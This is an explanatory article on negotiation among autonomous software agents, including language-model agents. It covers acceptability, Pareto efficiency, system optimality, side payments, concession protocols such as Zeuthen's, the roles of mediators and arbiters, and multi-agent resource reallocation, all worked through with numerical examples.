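# Pareto efficiency and system optimality in negotiation among autonomous AI agents

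## What makes a deal acceptable, efficient or best for the group

In automated negotiation, software agents with different goals exchange proposals until they settle on a joint decision or give up. The agents may be programs that share out delivery work, aircraft that need to agree on a landing order, or language models that buy and sell for people. Each agent judges proposals by its own measure of what is good, which may not match the other agents' interests. Computer scientists have studied such systems since around 1980, mostly with tools from game theory and welfare economics.

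An outcome that every agent accepts is often not the best one for the group. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 160 pairs of language-model agents negotiated over five issues at once. They reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but in 99.3% of those agreements, another deal would have helped one side without hurting the other.

Three questions help to explain results like this in any system of negotiating agents: what acceptance by every agent guaranteed, how the starting options affected the result, and how a central party, if there was one, helped or harmed it. Answering them requires a few definitions, and a small example is enough to show that a deal can meet one definition without meeting another.

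### Four options and two agents

Two agents can agree on one of four options. The table gives the benefit of each option to each agent, in the same units.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Acceptable to both | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | No |
| A | 4 | 4 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 9 | 1 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes | No |
| D | 12 | −1 | 11 | No | Yes |

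The *option set* consists of the outcomes the agents can propose or choose. The *disagreement outcome* is what each agent gets if they reach no deal, here (0, 0). An option is *acceptable* to an agent ("individually rational" in game theory) if, by the agent's own measure, it is at least as good as the alternative it would otherwise face. A, B and C are acceptable to both agents. D is unacceptable to agent 2, which would lose 1 rather than get 0 with no deal.

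That alternative differs from system to system. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare a deal with the agent's cost of reaching its goal alone. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006), agents compare a deal with the resources they already hold and accept only a strict gain. The choice of alternative affects which deals are acceptable. If agent 2 had a standing offer worth 2 from somebody else, B would no longer be acceptable, and the best total the two agents could agree on would drop from 10 to 8.

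An agent can also misjudge a deal and accept one that is not acceptable in this sense. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate supply contracts and then carry them out while prices shifted and goods spoiled. In one of the more uncertain environments, only three of nine model pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides.

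An outcome is *Pareto-efficient*, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no other available outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none. C is not Pareto-efficient, since A gives both agents 4 instead of 3. A, B and D are, because moving from any of them to another outcome makes at least one agent worse off. These three form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of all Pareto-efficient outcomes.

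An option can be acceptable but inefficient, like C, or efficient but unacceptable, like D. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the deals that are both acceptable and efficient the "negotiation set", which here contains A and B. The set can be empty. In one of their examples, two agents move blocks between slots on a table. Each could reach its own goal alone with 2 units of work, but achieving both goals takes at least 8 units in total. However the agents divide that work, at least one of them would have to do 4 or more units, and it would refuse.

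Calling an outcome best for the group also requires a *joint objective*, which measures how well the system does as a whole. The usual choice is the sum of the agents' benefits, or of their costs, in which case lower is better. The *system optimum* is the outcome that scores best on the joint objective. If the objective is the sum, the system optimum is D, the only option that agent 2 rejects.

An outcome's *optimality gap* is how far it falls short of the system optimum: 3 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) instead uses an efficiency ratio, the achieved sum divided by the best possible sum, which is 73% for A and 91% for B. Ratios make it easier to compare negotiations of different sizes, but they depend on where zero is set on the benefit scale. Adding 10 to every benefit in the table leaves A's gap at 3 but raises its ratio to 90%.

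Any outcome with the highest sum is Pareto-efficient, because a change that helped one agent and hurt none would raise the sum further. A Pareto-efficient outcome need not have the highest sum, though; A is Pareto-efficient but has a lower sum than B. Zlotkin and Rosenschein gave Pareto efficiency the main role in their own evaluation because a self-interested agent will not generally take less for itself just to raise the system's total. In the example, agents that cannot compensate each other can reach a total of at most 10, by choosing B. They may well fall short of that, because Agent 2 prefers A, and two agents that stop at the first deal both find acceptable might end up at C.

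### What side payments change

Agents may also be able to make *side payments*, which are transfers of money or credits between them to make a deal acceptable. If agent 1 pays 6 to agent 2 as part of D, the result is (6, 5), which is better than A for both of them. A payment of 2.5 instead gives (9.5, 1.5), which is better than B for both. Allowing side payments therefore removes A and B from the Pareto frontier, leaving only D.

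In general, if agents can pay each other any amount and all value money equally, an outcome is Pareto-efficient exactly when its option maximises the sum of the agents' benefits. In *Price & Choose*, Echenique and Núñez (2022) cite this as a well-known result. To prove it, let uᵢ(a) be agent i's benefit from option a, and tᵢ the money it receives, negative if it pays. Agent i ends up with uᵢ(a) + tᵢ. Since every payment goes from one agent to another, the tᵢ add up to zero, and the group's total is Σuᵢ(a) whatever the payments are.

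- Suppose that option a maximises the sum. An outcome that was better for one agent and worse for none would have a larger total. No option offers a larger total, so the outcome with a is Pareto-efficient.
- Suppose that a does not maximise the sum, and that the sum for some option b is larger by S. Switch to b, and set the payments so that each of the n agents ends up with what it had before plus S/n. These payments add up to zero, because b yields exactly S more than a. Every agent is now better off, so the outcome with a was not Pareto-efficient.

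In the example, switching from A to D raises the sum by 3. A payment of 6.5 splits this gain equally and leaves each agent with 5.5. Endriss and colleagues use the same equal split to prove the companion result that payments can make a deal worthwhile for everyone involved if and only if the deal raises the sum.

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a market with this structure. The models bargained over a price together with other terms, such as the length of a lease or the speed of delivery. The price lowers the buyer's payoff and raises the seller's by the same amount, so only the other terms can change the total. For one buyer and one seller, the frontier is therefore a straight line containing every way of dividing the largest possible surplus. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but on average they left between 33% and 43% of that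 surplus unclaimed, depending on the model. The theorem locates the frontier but does not guarantee that agents will reach it, especially when they gain by keeping their preferences private.

The theorem needs both of its conditions. Suppose first that agent 1 can afford to pay only 2. Agent 2 would then get at most 1 from D and at most 3 from B, compared with 4 from A. Neither option can replace A without hurting agent 2, so A is Pareto-efficient again with a total of 8. Now suppose instead that money is plentiful but worth only half as much to agent 2. To match the 4 that it gets from A, agent 2 would need a payment of 10 under D, which leaves agent 1 with 2, or a payment of 6 under B, which leaves agent 1 with 3. Agent 1 would be worse off than under A in both cases, so A is still Pareto-efficient. Unequal valuations can easily arise in practice. Aircraft that trade credits, for instance,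 may each put a different private value on a credit.

The theorem also does not determine how the agents divide the total. Any payment between 1 and 12 makes D acceptable to both, with results from (11, 0) to (0, 11). The result within that range depends largely on the *protocol*, the rules for who may propose what, when, and how a deal becomes final.

In the protocol that Echenique and Núñez propose, one agent sets a price for every outcome, positive or negative, so that the prices add up to zero. The second agent picks an outcome and pays its price. They prove that if the agents know each other's preferences and both play as well as they can, the second agent always picks an outcome with the largest sum of the two agents' utilities. The first agent does best to set prices that make the second indifferent between all outcomes, since otherwise it could have kept more money. It can then get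 the second agent to pick the outcome the first likes best by lowering that outcome's price very slightly.

In the table, agent 2's average benefit is 1.4 over five outcomes, counting no deal as the fifth. Under the protocol, agent 1 therefore sets each price at agent 2's benefit minus 1.4, which for D is −2.4. Agent 2 picks D and receives 2.4, and the result is (9.6, 1.4). If agent 2 sets the prices instead, the result is (5.6, 5.4). The total is 11 both times, but each agent gets 4 more by going first. When agent 1 goes first, agent 2 does much worse at the system optimum than under A.

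### What the option set rules out

Without B and D on the list, the best total is 8, from A, however well the agents negotiate. Side payments do not raise that total because they only move benefit from one agent to another.

On the shortened list, A is acceptable, Pareto-efficient and the system optimum. Someone who saw only that list would report an optimality gap of zero, but the gap is 3 when measured against the original four options. A negotiated outcome is therefore efficient only relative to a particular set of options, so it helps to know who drew up the set and what they left out.

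*Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in a method for air traffic agents to reach consensus without a coordinator. The method guarantees an outcome that each agent finds acceptable, but it does not improve the options the agents bring to it, all of which may be poor.

Experimenters can avoid the difficulty by making the list of possible deals finite. Li and colleagues used five issues with five possible settings each, which gives 3,125 packages, and computed the value of every one. This is impossible for contracts in ordinary language, because the parties can always add another clause. The system optimum is then usually unknown, and researchers have to estimate or bound it.

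Adding options to the list can lower the total that the agents reach, even though it can never lower the best possible total. If A is the only option, two sensible agents agree on it and get a total of 8, but if C is added, they may settle for 6.

### Choosing a joint objective

The sum is convenient, and Endriss and colleagues remark that much of the literature on multi-agent systems adopts it without discussion. Other measures rank the same options differently.

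Alternatively, an outcome can be judged by how well its worst-off agent does. A then comes first with 4, followed by C with 3, B with 1 and D with −1. This measure ranks C above B, although C wastes benefit that both agents could have had. It can also produce ties. Endriss and colleagues give an example with three agents and two indivisible items, in which at least one agent always gets nothing, so the worst-off agent always scores zero. They break such ties by comparing the next-worst-off agents, and so on upwards.

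Another is the *Nash product*, the agents' gains over the disagreement outcome multiplied together. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposed the acceptable outcome with the largest product as the solution to two-party bargaining. A scores 16, while B and C tie at 9 because B's lopsided split lowers the product as much as C's waste does. D is excluded because it leaves agent 2 worse off than disagreement would.

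One advantage of the Nash product over the sum is that it does not require the agents' benefits to be in common units. If agent 2 reports its benefits in units one-tenth the size, the sums become 44 for A, 19 for B and 2 for D, so the system optimum changes from D to A even though the deals are the same. The Nash products all grow tenfold and keep their order. Acceptability and Pareto efficiency do not change either. Zlotkin and Rosenschein explicitly assume that designers can convert all the agents' benefits into common units. This assumption is easy to accept when the benefits are money or when one organisation builds every agent, and harder to accept otherwise.

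Endriss and colleagues hold that the choice of objective depends on the application. For an earth observation satellite jointly funded by several owners, each owner's agent should get a fair share, so a natural measure is the utility of the worst-off agent. For internet trade between agents with no obligations to each other, they think the sum of utilities fits better because it reflects the overall profit.

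Payments reduce the conflict between these measures. If the agents in the example can split the proceeds of D equally, each gets 5.5, which maximizes the sum, the worst-off agent's payoff and the Nash product. Where there is no money, a lottery can sometimes serve the same purpose. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe two joint plans, one with roles that cost 6 and 3, the other with two roles that cost 5 each. The first plan has a lower total cost, but the second looks fairer. If the agents toss a coin for the roles in the first plan, each has an expected cost of 4.5, which both prefer to a certain cost of 5, although one of them will still bear the cost of 6.

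Unlike all of these, a safety limit rules options out instead of ranking them. If D would bring two aircraft too close together, the limit excludes it, however large the total benefit or any payment offered. The agents' own benefits may not reflect the danger at all, particularly when it falls on people who have no agent in the negotiation.

### Mediators, overseers and arbiters

Many systems add a central party to the negotiating agents. How much it can do for the joint objective depends on its powers.

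A *mediator* proposes outcomes that the agents may refuse. The term has the same meaning in commercial law, where the model law of UNCITRAL (2018), the United Nations commission on trade law, lets a mediator propose a settlement at any stage but not impose one. The mediator may also meet each party separately and must keep what a party says confidential if asked, which gives the parties some reason to reveal what they would hide from each other. In the example, a mediator could suggest D with a payment of 6, which the agents might not have thought of, but could not get them to accept D without a payment. Game theorists sometimes use the word differently. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), a mediator is a third party to whom players may delegate their moves.

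An *overseer* sets charges, weights or rules but does not choose the outcome. *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* (2026) describes such an authority, which adjusts a tax while the agents make their own decisions. The arbitrator in Echenique and Núñez's story is also an overseer, a judge who does not know what a divorcing couple wants and gives them a pricing procedure to follow.

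Charges can change which deals are acceptable. Suppose an overseer imposes a fine of 2 on agent 2 for walking away. The disagreement outcome becomes (0, −2), so D, at (12, −1), is now acceptable to both agents. Agent 2 accepts D even though it gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it would have got by walking away before the fine.

An *arbiter* makes a decision that binds the agents. ICSID's *Post-Award Remedies*, a guide from the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, explains that arbitral awards in international disputes are likewise final and binding on the parties. A party can still ask a local court to set an award aside. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a mediator may not also arbitrate the same dispute unless the parties agree.

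An arbiter could impose D without any payment or fine and reach the total of 11, leaving agent 2 worse off. To know to choose D, it would need the figures in the table, which the agents may have reasons to misstate. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prefer to avoid a central decision maker because it can become a bottleneck and its failure can bring down the whole system. Endriss and colleagues note that central procedures such as auctions need only simple communication, but that it may be hard to find an agent with enough computing power to run one, or an agent that all the others trust.

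## Two agents that concede step by step

The simplest way to picture a negotiation is that each side opens with a proposal that suits itself and then gives ground until the two sides meet. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, describe rules of this kind for two software agents, the *monotonic concession protocol*:

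- In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time.
- After the first round, each agent either repeats its last proposal or concedes, which means proposing a deal that is better for the other agent. It cannot take a concession back.
- The agents agree as soon as one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would. If this holds in both directions, a coin toss decides between the two proposals.
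- If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation ends in conflict and both get the disagreement outcome.

The process always ends because a finite option set allows only a finite number of concessions. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) excludes from the option set any deal that is worse for either agent than conflict, so any agreement is acceptable to both. The rules alone do not guarantee that the agreement is Pareto-efficient. For example, if both agents opened with the inefficient option C from the earlier table, they would agree on it in the first round.

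### Who should concede

The economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested that the next concession should come from the agent that is less willing to risk conflict. If conflict gives both agents zero, agent i's willingness to risk it is

riskᵢ = (uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(xⱼ)) / uᵢ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is agent i's current proposal, xⱼ is the other agent's, and uᵢ is agent i's benefit. The top of the fraction is what the agent loses by giving in, and the bottom is what it loses if the talks fail. An agent that would lose almost as much by giving in as by failing has little reason to give in, so it holds out.

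Suppose that there are only two possible deals, P and Q.

| Deal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

Agent 1 proposes P and agent 2 proposes Q. Agent 1's risk is (8 − 5)/8 = 3/8, and agent 2's is (4 − 2)/4 = 2/4. Agent 1 has the lower risk, so it concedes and they settle on Q.

The game theorist John Harsanyi interpreted these fractions as the highest chance of the other agent refusing that each agent can tolerate. When agent 1 refuses Q, it gets 8 if agent 2 gives way and nothing if agent 2 also refuses. If the chance that agent 2 refuses is 3/8, agent 1 can expect 5/8 × 8 = 5, the same as it would get by accepting Q. Agent 1 should therefore hold out only if the chance is below 3/8. For agent 2, the limit is 1/2. Endriss notes that this argument overlooks the possibility that both agents accept at once, but that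 including it leads to the same rule.

P and Q are both acceptable and Pareto-efficient, so both belong to the negotiation set, and acceptability could not have been used to choose between them. The Zeuthen strategy selected the deal with the higher Nash product, although its sum was lower, and it always selects by product. Agent 1's risk can be rewritten as 1 − u₁(Q)/u₁(P), and agent 2's as 1 − u₂(P)/u₂(Q). Agent 1's risk is smaller exactly when u₁(Q) × u₂(Q) is larger than u₁(P) × u₂(P). So in every round the agent whose proposal has the lower product concedes, and the agents finish at a deal with the highest product.

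Neither agent set out to maximise the product. If the goal is to maximise the sum, Q has an optimality gap of 1, which the strategy will not close. A side payment could close it. If the agents choose P and agent 1 pays 2.5 to agent 2, the result is (5.5, 4.5), which is better than Q for both.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein say explicitly that the designers agree on maximising the product, rather than the agents deciding to do so while negotiating. They imagine representatives of several companies meeting to compare protocols before anyone builds an agent. No central party takes part in the negotiation, but the designers act as an overseer in advance by choosing a joint objective when they recommend the Zeuthen strategy.

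When the two risks are equal, an agent can gain by deviating from the strategy. Suppose agent 1 proposes (6, 3) and agent 2 proposes (3, 6). Both risks are 1/2, so both agents should concede, and the coin toss then gives each of them 4.5 on average. But an agent that expects the other to concede can get 6 by refusing to concede, and if both refuse they get nothing. The agents can remove this incentive by each conceding at random with probability 2/3, since neither can then do better by changing only its own behaviour. The talks then fail one time in nine, and each agent gets only 4 on average.

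A simpler *one-step protocol*, also by Rosenschein and Zlotkin, avoids this problem. Each agent submits one proposal, and the one with the higher Nash product is adopted. Each agent's best strategy is to propose the deal it prefers among those with the highest product. The rules state the joint objective explicitly, but applying them requires knowing both agents' true benefits.

### Sharing work by lottery

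In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, two postmen each have letters to deliver, and each wants a short trip. They can swap letters for free before they leave the post office. If they make no deal, each delivers its own letters, so a deal is acceptable if it does not lengthen either agent's expected trip. The negotiation set is never empty, because the agents can always keep their own letters, and any deal that shortens one agent's expected trip without lengthening the other's is also acceptable.

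A *pure deal* divides the letters between the two agents. A *mixed deal* divides them into two bundles and uses a lottery with agreed odds to decide who takes which bundle. An *all-or-nothing deal* is a mixed deal in which one bundle contains every letter.

Suppose that agent 1's own round costs 6, agent 2's costs 4, and a single round covering all the letters costs 7. Letting one agent deliver them all saves the pair 3. If agent 1 makes the full round with probability 9/14, its expected cost is 4.5 and agent 2's is 2.5, so each saves 1.5. This equal split has the highest Nash product.

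Maximizing the product of the agents' utilities does not conflict with maximizing their sum here. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that, if combining two sets of tasks never costs more than doing them separately, every mixed deal in the negotiation set saves the same total, which is the most the agents could save. Changing the probabilities in a mixed deal only moves benefit from one agent to the other, as a side payment would.

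This depends on both agents having the same cost for any set of tasks and caring only about average costs. They must also honour the result of the draw, because the loser has to travel 7, which is further than either would have gone alone, and would then prefer to back out.

### What agents gain by misstating their tasks

If agents know only their own tasks, they first declare them and then negotiate over the declared tasks. In the example above, agent 1 can claim an extra letter for an address it already passes. Its own round still costs 6, but the full round now appears to cost 9 because the extra address is out of the way on that route. The apparent saving shrinks from 3 to 1, and the agents again split it equally.

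Agent 1 now makes the full round with probability 11/18. When it does, it skips the invented letter and travels only 7, so its real saving is 1.72 instead of 1.5. Agent 2's saving drops from 1.5 to 0.5. Together they save about 2.2 instead of 3, although the deal looks efficient on the declared tasks. The lie is hard to detect because, if agent 2 loses the draw, agent 1 can write a letter on the spot and hand it over. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that an agent that knows its own round is the longer one can always construct a lie like this, which may help it and never hurts it, even if it does not know the other's letters.

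An agent can also gain by hiding a letter. Suppose both agents have letters for the same two addresses, which lie in different directions at distances of 1 and 2. If only pure deals are possible, honest agents each visit one address, and the shorter trip is assigned at random. If agent 1 hides its letter for the nearer address, the product rule always gives agent 1 the shorter trip and agent 2 the longer one. The total distance does not change.

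Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that no such lie benefits the agent telling it when deals are all-or-nothing and extra tasks never add more cost to a set of tasks than to a smaller set within it. Sending faxes meets the cost condition if each connection has a fixed price. Delivering letters on an arbitrary road network does not, because the invented letter added nothing to agent 1's own round but 2 to the full round.

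### Which deals exist at all

Postmen do not get in each other's way, but agents that rearrange the same blocks can. Zlotkin and Rosenschein work out when two such agents have any acceptable deal, allowing a lottery over who plays which role. There must be a joint plan that achieves both goals and meets two conditions:

- The plan's total cost is no more than the agents would spend in total if each worked alone.
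- The cheaper role costs no more than the smaller of the two amounts they would spend alone.

The second condition matters when the agents' costs are very unequal. If working alone would cost them 10 and 2, a plan with two roles costing 5 each saves 2 overall, but no lottery over the roles can bring the second agent's cost below 5.

The actions available to the agents affect which plans meet the conditions. Swapping two stacked blocks takes at least four moves if each move lifts a block and puts it down in one action. If lifting and putting down are separate actions, two agents can make the swap with two moves' worth of work, because each can hold a block while the other acts. A designer who left out the separate actions would rule out the deals that require less work before the negotiation began.

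Whether a deal is acceptable also depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the earlier blocks example, the best joint plan had roles costing 6 and 2, and no deal was acceptable to agents that could each work alone at a cost of 2. But the agents are not alone, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein also compare the cost of a deal with the *worth* of a goal, the highest cost an agent would accept to achieve it. If the goals are worth 3 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2, the same plan leaves a benefit of 1 to share. The agents share it equally if agent 1 gets the role that costs 2 with probability 7/8.

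The expected costs are then 2.5 for agent 1 and 5.5 for agent 2, so the agent that values its goal more does more of the work. This gives both agents a reason to understate what their goals are worth. If agent 2 claimed 5.5 instead of 6, its expected cost would fall to 5.25. But if agent 1 also claimed 2.4 instead of 3, the claims would total 7.9, less than the plan's cost of 8, and the agents would find no deal even though an acceptable one existed.

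### Three or more agents

More than two agents reach agreement when one of them makes a proposal that every other agent values at least as much as its own. A concession is harder to define, because a new proposal can be better for one agent and worse for another. Endriss compares seven definitions, which are equivalent for two agents provided that neither makes a Pareto-inefficient proposal.

| Concession | What the new proposal must do | Always ends? | Avoids deadlock? | Can the others check it? |
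|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Benefit every other agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak | Benefit at least one other agent | No | Yes | If they share reports |
| Pareto | Benefit at least one other agent and hurt none of them | Yes | No | If they share reports |
| Utilitarian | Raise the sum of the others' benefits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Raise the benefit of the worst-off other agent | Yes | No | No |
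| Nash | Raise the product of the others' benefits | Yes | Only if every deal gives every agent more than zero | No |
| Egocentric | Be worse for the proposer | Yes | Yes | No |

In a deadlock, no agent can make a permitted concession, even if it is willing to give way. Suppose two of four agents prefer and propose A, while the other two prefer and propose B. Under the Pareto definition, no agent may switch sides, because that would make its ally worse off. The talks end in conflict, which may be worse for all four than either A or B.

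None of the definitions of concession guarantees that negotiation ends, avoids deadlock and lets other agents verify a concession without private information. The definitions that meet the first two conditions fail the third because they depend on a sum or product of utilities, or on the proposer's own utility. Under the weak definition, an agent can alternate forever between two proposals, each better for a different agent. Endriss considers deadlock the more serious fault because a designer can fix endless negotiation by tightening a definition, but can fix deadlock only by loosening it.

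The Zeuthen strategy is also hard to extend to more than two agents. One natural extension calculates each agent's risk by comparing its own proposal with the current proposal that is worst for it. In an example from Endriss, three agents propose deals worth (10, 9, 9), (8, 10, 5) and (8, 5, 10). Their risks are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so agent 1, with the lowest risk, should concede. But its proposal has by far the highest sum and product, and switching to either of the other deals would not get the other agents to concede.

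In another extension, the agent whose proposal has the lowest product concedes. This can fail too, because the agents may agree before the product has reached its maximum. Endriss gives a case where the proposals are worth (5, 3, 3), (4, 2, 10) and (4, 10, 2) to the three agents. The first satisfies everyone, since agents 2 and 3 would get only 2 each from their own proposals, so the talks stop at a product of 45, although either of the other proposals would have given 80. He acknowledges that the case is somewhat unrealistic, because agents 2 and 3 did not open with their favourite deals.

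Pareto efficiency also becomes a weaker standard as groups grow, because more options meet it. *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2016) cites a formula for the expected number of efficient options when all preference rankings are equally likely. With ten options, about 3 are efficient for two agents and about 8 for five. In data on people's tastes in films, books and sushi, the number grew more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because many people like the same things. The paper also proves that if no agent is indifferent between any two options, an option that is efficient for a subgroup stays efficient when more agents join. A few agents can therefore find efficient options for the whole group, but the other agents may not accept them.

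### Many issues and private preferences

An agent using the Zeuthen strategy has to know how much the other would gain from each proposal. It may also have to search a very large set of options, since 100 yes-or-no issues give 2¹⁰⁰ possible packages. Mohammad's *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation* describes two main directions in recent research. One develops better strategies for a simple protocol in which agents take turns making offers, and the other designs mechanisms that need a trusted third party.

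*An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) describes how two agents can negotiate over many issues without revealing their preferences to each other. The protocol puts the issues in a random order and arranges the packages as a tree, in which each level settles one more issue. In every round, each agent privately marks the branch that contains the best package still open to it. Once both agents have marked the same branch, the protocol splits it into one branch for each possible setting of the next issue. A complete package that both have marked becomes a provisional deal.

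No other package can be better for both agents, because both would have marked the branches leading to it first. A second phase searches for packages that one agent prefers and the other does not mind accepting instead. The final deal is provably Pareto-efficient. In simulations with 100 yes-or-no issues, each agent considered about 155 packages on average, and the whole negotiation took about 30 seconds.

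The proof assumes that each agent always marks its best remaining branch, even if it might gain by holding back. Each agent's marks are hidden from the other, so a neutral program presumably has to keep the tree. The protocol also works when agents can only rank packages. Rankings provide no numerical benefits to add or multiply, so the protocol has no joint objective for choosing among the efficient deals, and the paper leaves the fairness of the result to future work.

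## Reallocating resources through deals that everyone accepts

The negotiations described so far end with a single agreement. Agents that own items can also trade repeatedly, with each deal starting from the allocation the previous one produced. Endriss and colleagues analyse this process for a finite number of agents holding a finite number of indivisible items. Each agent assigns a value to every *bundle* (set of items) it could hold, and a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its items' separate values. A deal may move any number of items among any number of agents. In the main version of the framework, the joint objective is the sum of the agents' values for their own bundles.

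The agents are *myopic*, meaning that they judge each deal without counting on later ones. They compare it with their current holdings, which change with every trade. Dunne (2011), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, defends this assumption by comparing it to people's caution about chain letters. Someone asked to send $10 to each of five strangers, with the promise of a larger sum later, has good reason to refuse, because nobody guarantees the later payments. An agent that gives up a useful item now in the hope of a better trade later takes a similar risk. It may also lack the computing power to work out whether the better trade exists.

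The framework in Endriss and colleagues' 2005 overview also assumes that trading costs nothing, no agent joins or leaves, and each agent's valuation stays fixed during the negotiation and depends only on the resources it holds.

### Where a sequence of deals ends

Because side payments can make a deal acceptable to everyone in it exactly when the deal raises the sum, any sequence of acceptable deals, continued until no acceptable deal remains, ends at the system optimum. The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm first proved this in 1998, for agents that trade tasks. The proof has two steps:

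- The sequence must end. Every deal raises the sum, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation, and the number of allocations is finite.
- It cannot end below the optimum. If some other allocation has a higher sum than the current one, then moving straight to it is a deal that raises the sum, and suitable payments make that deal acceptable.

The second step relies on the agents being free to make any deal, including one that reallocates every item at once, so it is unsurprising that they can reach the optimum. Endriss and colleagues think the theorem is valuable because it covers *any* sequence of deals. Even a badly chosen early deal cannot prevent the agents from reaching the optimum, and if they run out of time, the deals they have made will still have increased the sum.

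Each agent needs plenty of money for this, since it may have to pay out nearly as much as it gains in value. Endriss and colleagues also assume that no agent prevents a worthwhile deal by understating what an item is worth to it.

*On Optimal Outcomes of Negotiations over Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons to study trade without money. Agents may not have enough money, and an agent may be able to say which of two bundles it prefers without being able to price either. Without money, agents make a deal if it leaves at least one of them better off and none worse off. Any sequence of such deals ends at a Pareto-efficient allocation, by the same argument as before. Each deal still raises the sum of the agents' utilities, so the sequence ends, and if the last allocation were inefficient, another deal would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off.

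That allocation may still be far from the system optimum. If an item is worth 4 to its owner and 7 to another agent, it stays with its owner. The result also requires agents to accept deals that leave them no better or worse off. An agent that refused such deals might keep an item that is useless to it but valuable to someone else. With money, a token payment would be enough to persuade the agent to give the item up.

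Designers can also build agents that accept only what Endriss and colleagues call *equitable* deals, in which the worst-off participant after the deal is better off than the worst-off participant before it. They prove that any sequence of equitable deals ends at an allocation that is as good as possible for the worst-off agent in the system. Suppose agent 1 holds item A and agent 2 holds item B. Agent 1 values A at 3 and B at 12, while agent 2 values A at 5 and B at 7. If they swap, their values change from (3, 7) to (12, 5). The swap is equitable because the lower value rises from 3 to 5. A rule that allowed only deals that narrow the gap between the agents would block it, because the gap grows from 4 to 7.

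Agent 2 loses 2 in this swap and receives nothing in return, so the deal is not acceptable by that agent's own measure. Endriss and colleagues suggest that an agent might agree to follow such a rule as a condition of entering the system, in which case whoever sets the condition acts as an overseer.

### Two items that are useful only as a pair

Most real protocols do not let agents rearrange everything at once. The simplest restriction is to let only one item change hands at a time, and the result then depends on who owns what at the start. Suppose two items are worthless separately, while the pair is worth 10 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2. The table shows the total value to the two agents when trade ends, for each starting allocation.

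| Who starts with the items | Sum at the start | One-item deals, with payments | Any deals, with payments | Any deals, no payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 has both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Each agent has one | 0 | 10 or 4 | 10 | 10 or 4 |
| Agent 2 has both | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

If agent 1 starts with both items, the system is already at its optimum and no deal can raise the sum.

If agent 2 starts with both items, one-item deals leave the total value at 4. Agent 2 would lose 4 by handing over one item, and agent 1 would gain nothing because a single item is no use to it, so no payment can make the deal acceptable to both. Handing over the other item as well would raise the total to 10, but myopic agents never make the first transfer. They could reach that total if they sometimes accepted a temporary loss, as in some mediated searches. A protocol that allows agent 2 to sell both items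 in one deal also solves the problem. At a price of 7 for the pair, each agent gains 3.

If each agent starts with one item, the first sale decides the result. Two sales are acceptable: agent 2 can sell its item to agent 1, which brings the sum to 10, or agent 1 can sell its item to agent 2, which brings the sum to 4 and leaves the agents at the dead end just described. Agent 1 can pay up to 10 and agent 2 only up to 4, so hard bargaining might favour the sale to agent 1. But the framework assumes only that agents refuse deals that harm them, so agent 1 could take the first profitable offer, sell its item for 1, and miss a gain of up to 10.

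Trade without payments ends at the same sums as one-item trade with payments, but for a different reason. Without money, it is Pareto-efficient for agent 2 to hold the pair, because any change that helps agent 1 hurts agent 2. With money, both agents would prefer a sale of the pair at 7, and only the one-item rule prevents it.

When the agents can make any deal and any payment, the starting allocation no longer affects the sum, but it still affects how the sum is divided. Agent 1 ends up with 10 if it owned the pair from the start. If agent 2 owned the pair, agent 1 has to pay more than 4 for it and ends up with less than 6.

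### Why agents may need larger deals

Sandholm sorted deals into types according to what moves between whom:

| Type | What moves |
|---|---|
| Single item | One item from one agent to another |
| Cluster | Several items from one agent to another |
| Swap | One item each way between two agents |
| Multi-agent | Items among any number of agents, with each passing at most one item to each of the others |
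| Combined | Any number of items among any number of agents |

Selling two items together is a cluster deal. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, in *Simple Negotiation Schemes for Agents with Simple Preferences*, give an example that needs a swap instead. Agent 1 values item X at 1, item Y at 2, and both together at 3. Agent 2 needs only one item and values either at 5. Agent 1 holds X and agent 2 holds Y, so their values sum to 6. If agent 2 gives up Y, it loses 5 and agent 1 gains 2. If agent 1 gives up X, it loses 1 and agent 2 gains nothing. Swapping the items raises the sum to 7.

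In another of their examples, three agents in a circle have to trade at the same time. Each agent holds an item worth 4 to it and wants the next agent's item, which is worth 5 to it. The third item is worth nothing to it, and so is any bundle of two or more items. If all three pass their items around the circle, the sum rises from 12 to 15 and each agent gains 1 without any payments. If only two swap, one gets the item it wants and the other gets a useless one, so the sum falls to 9.

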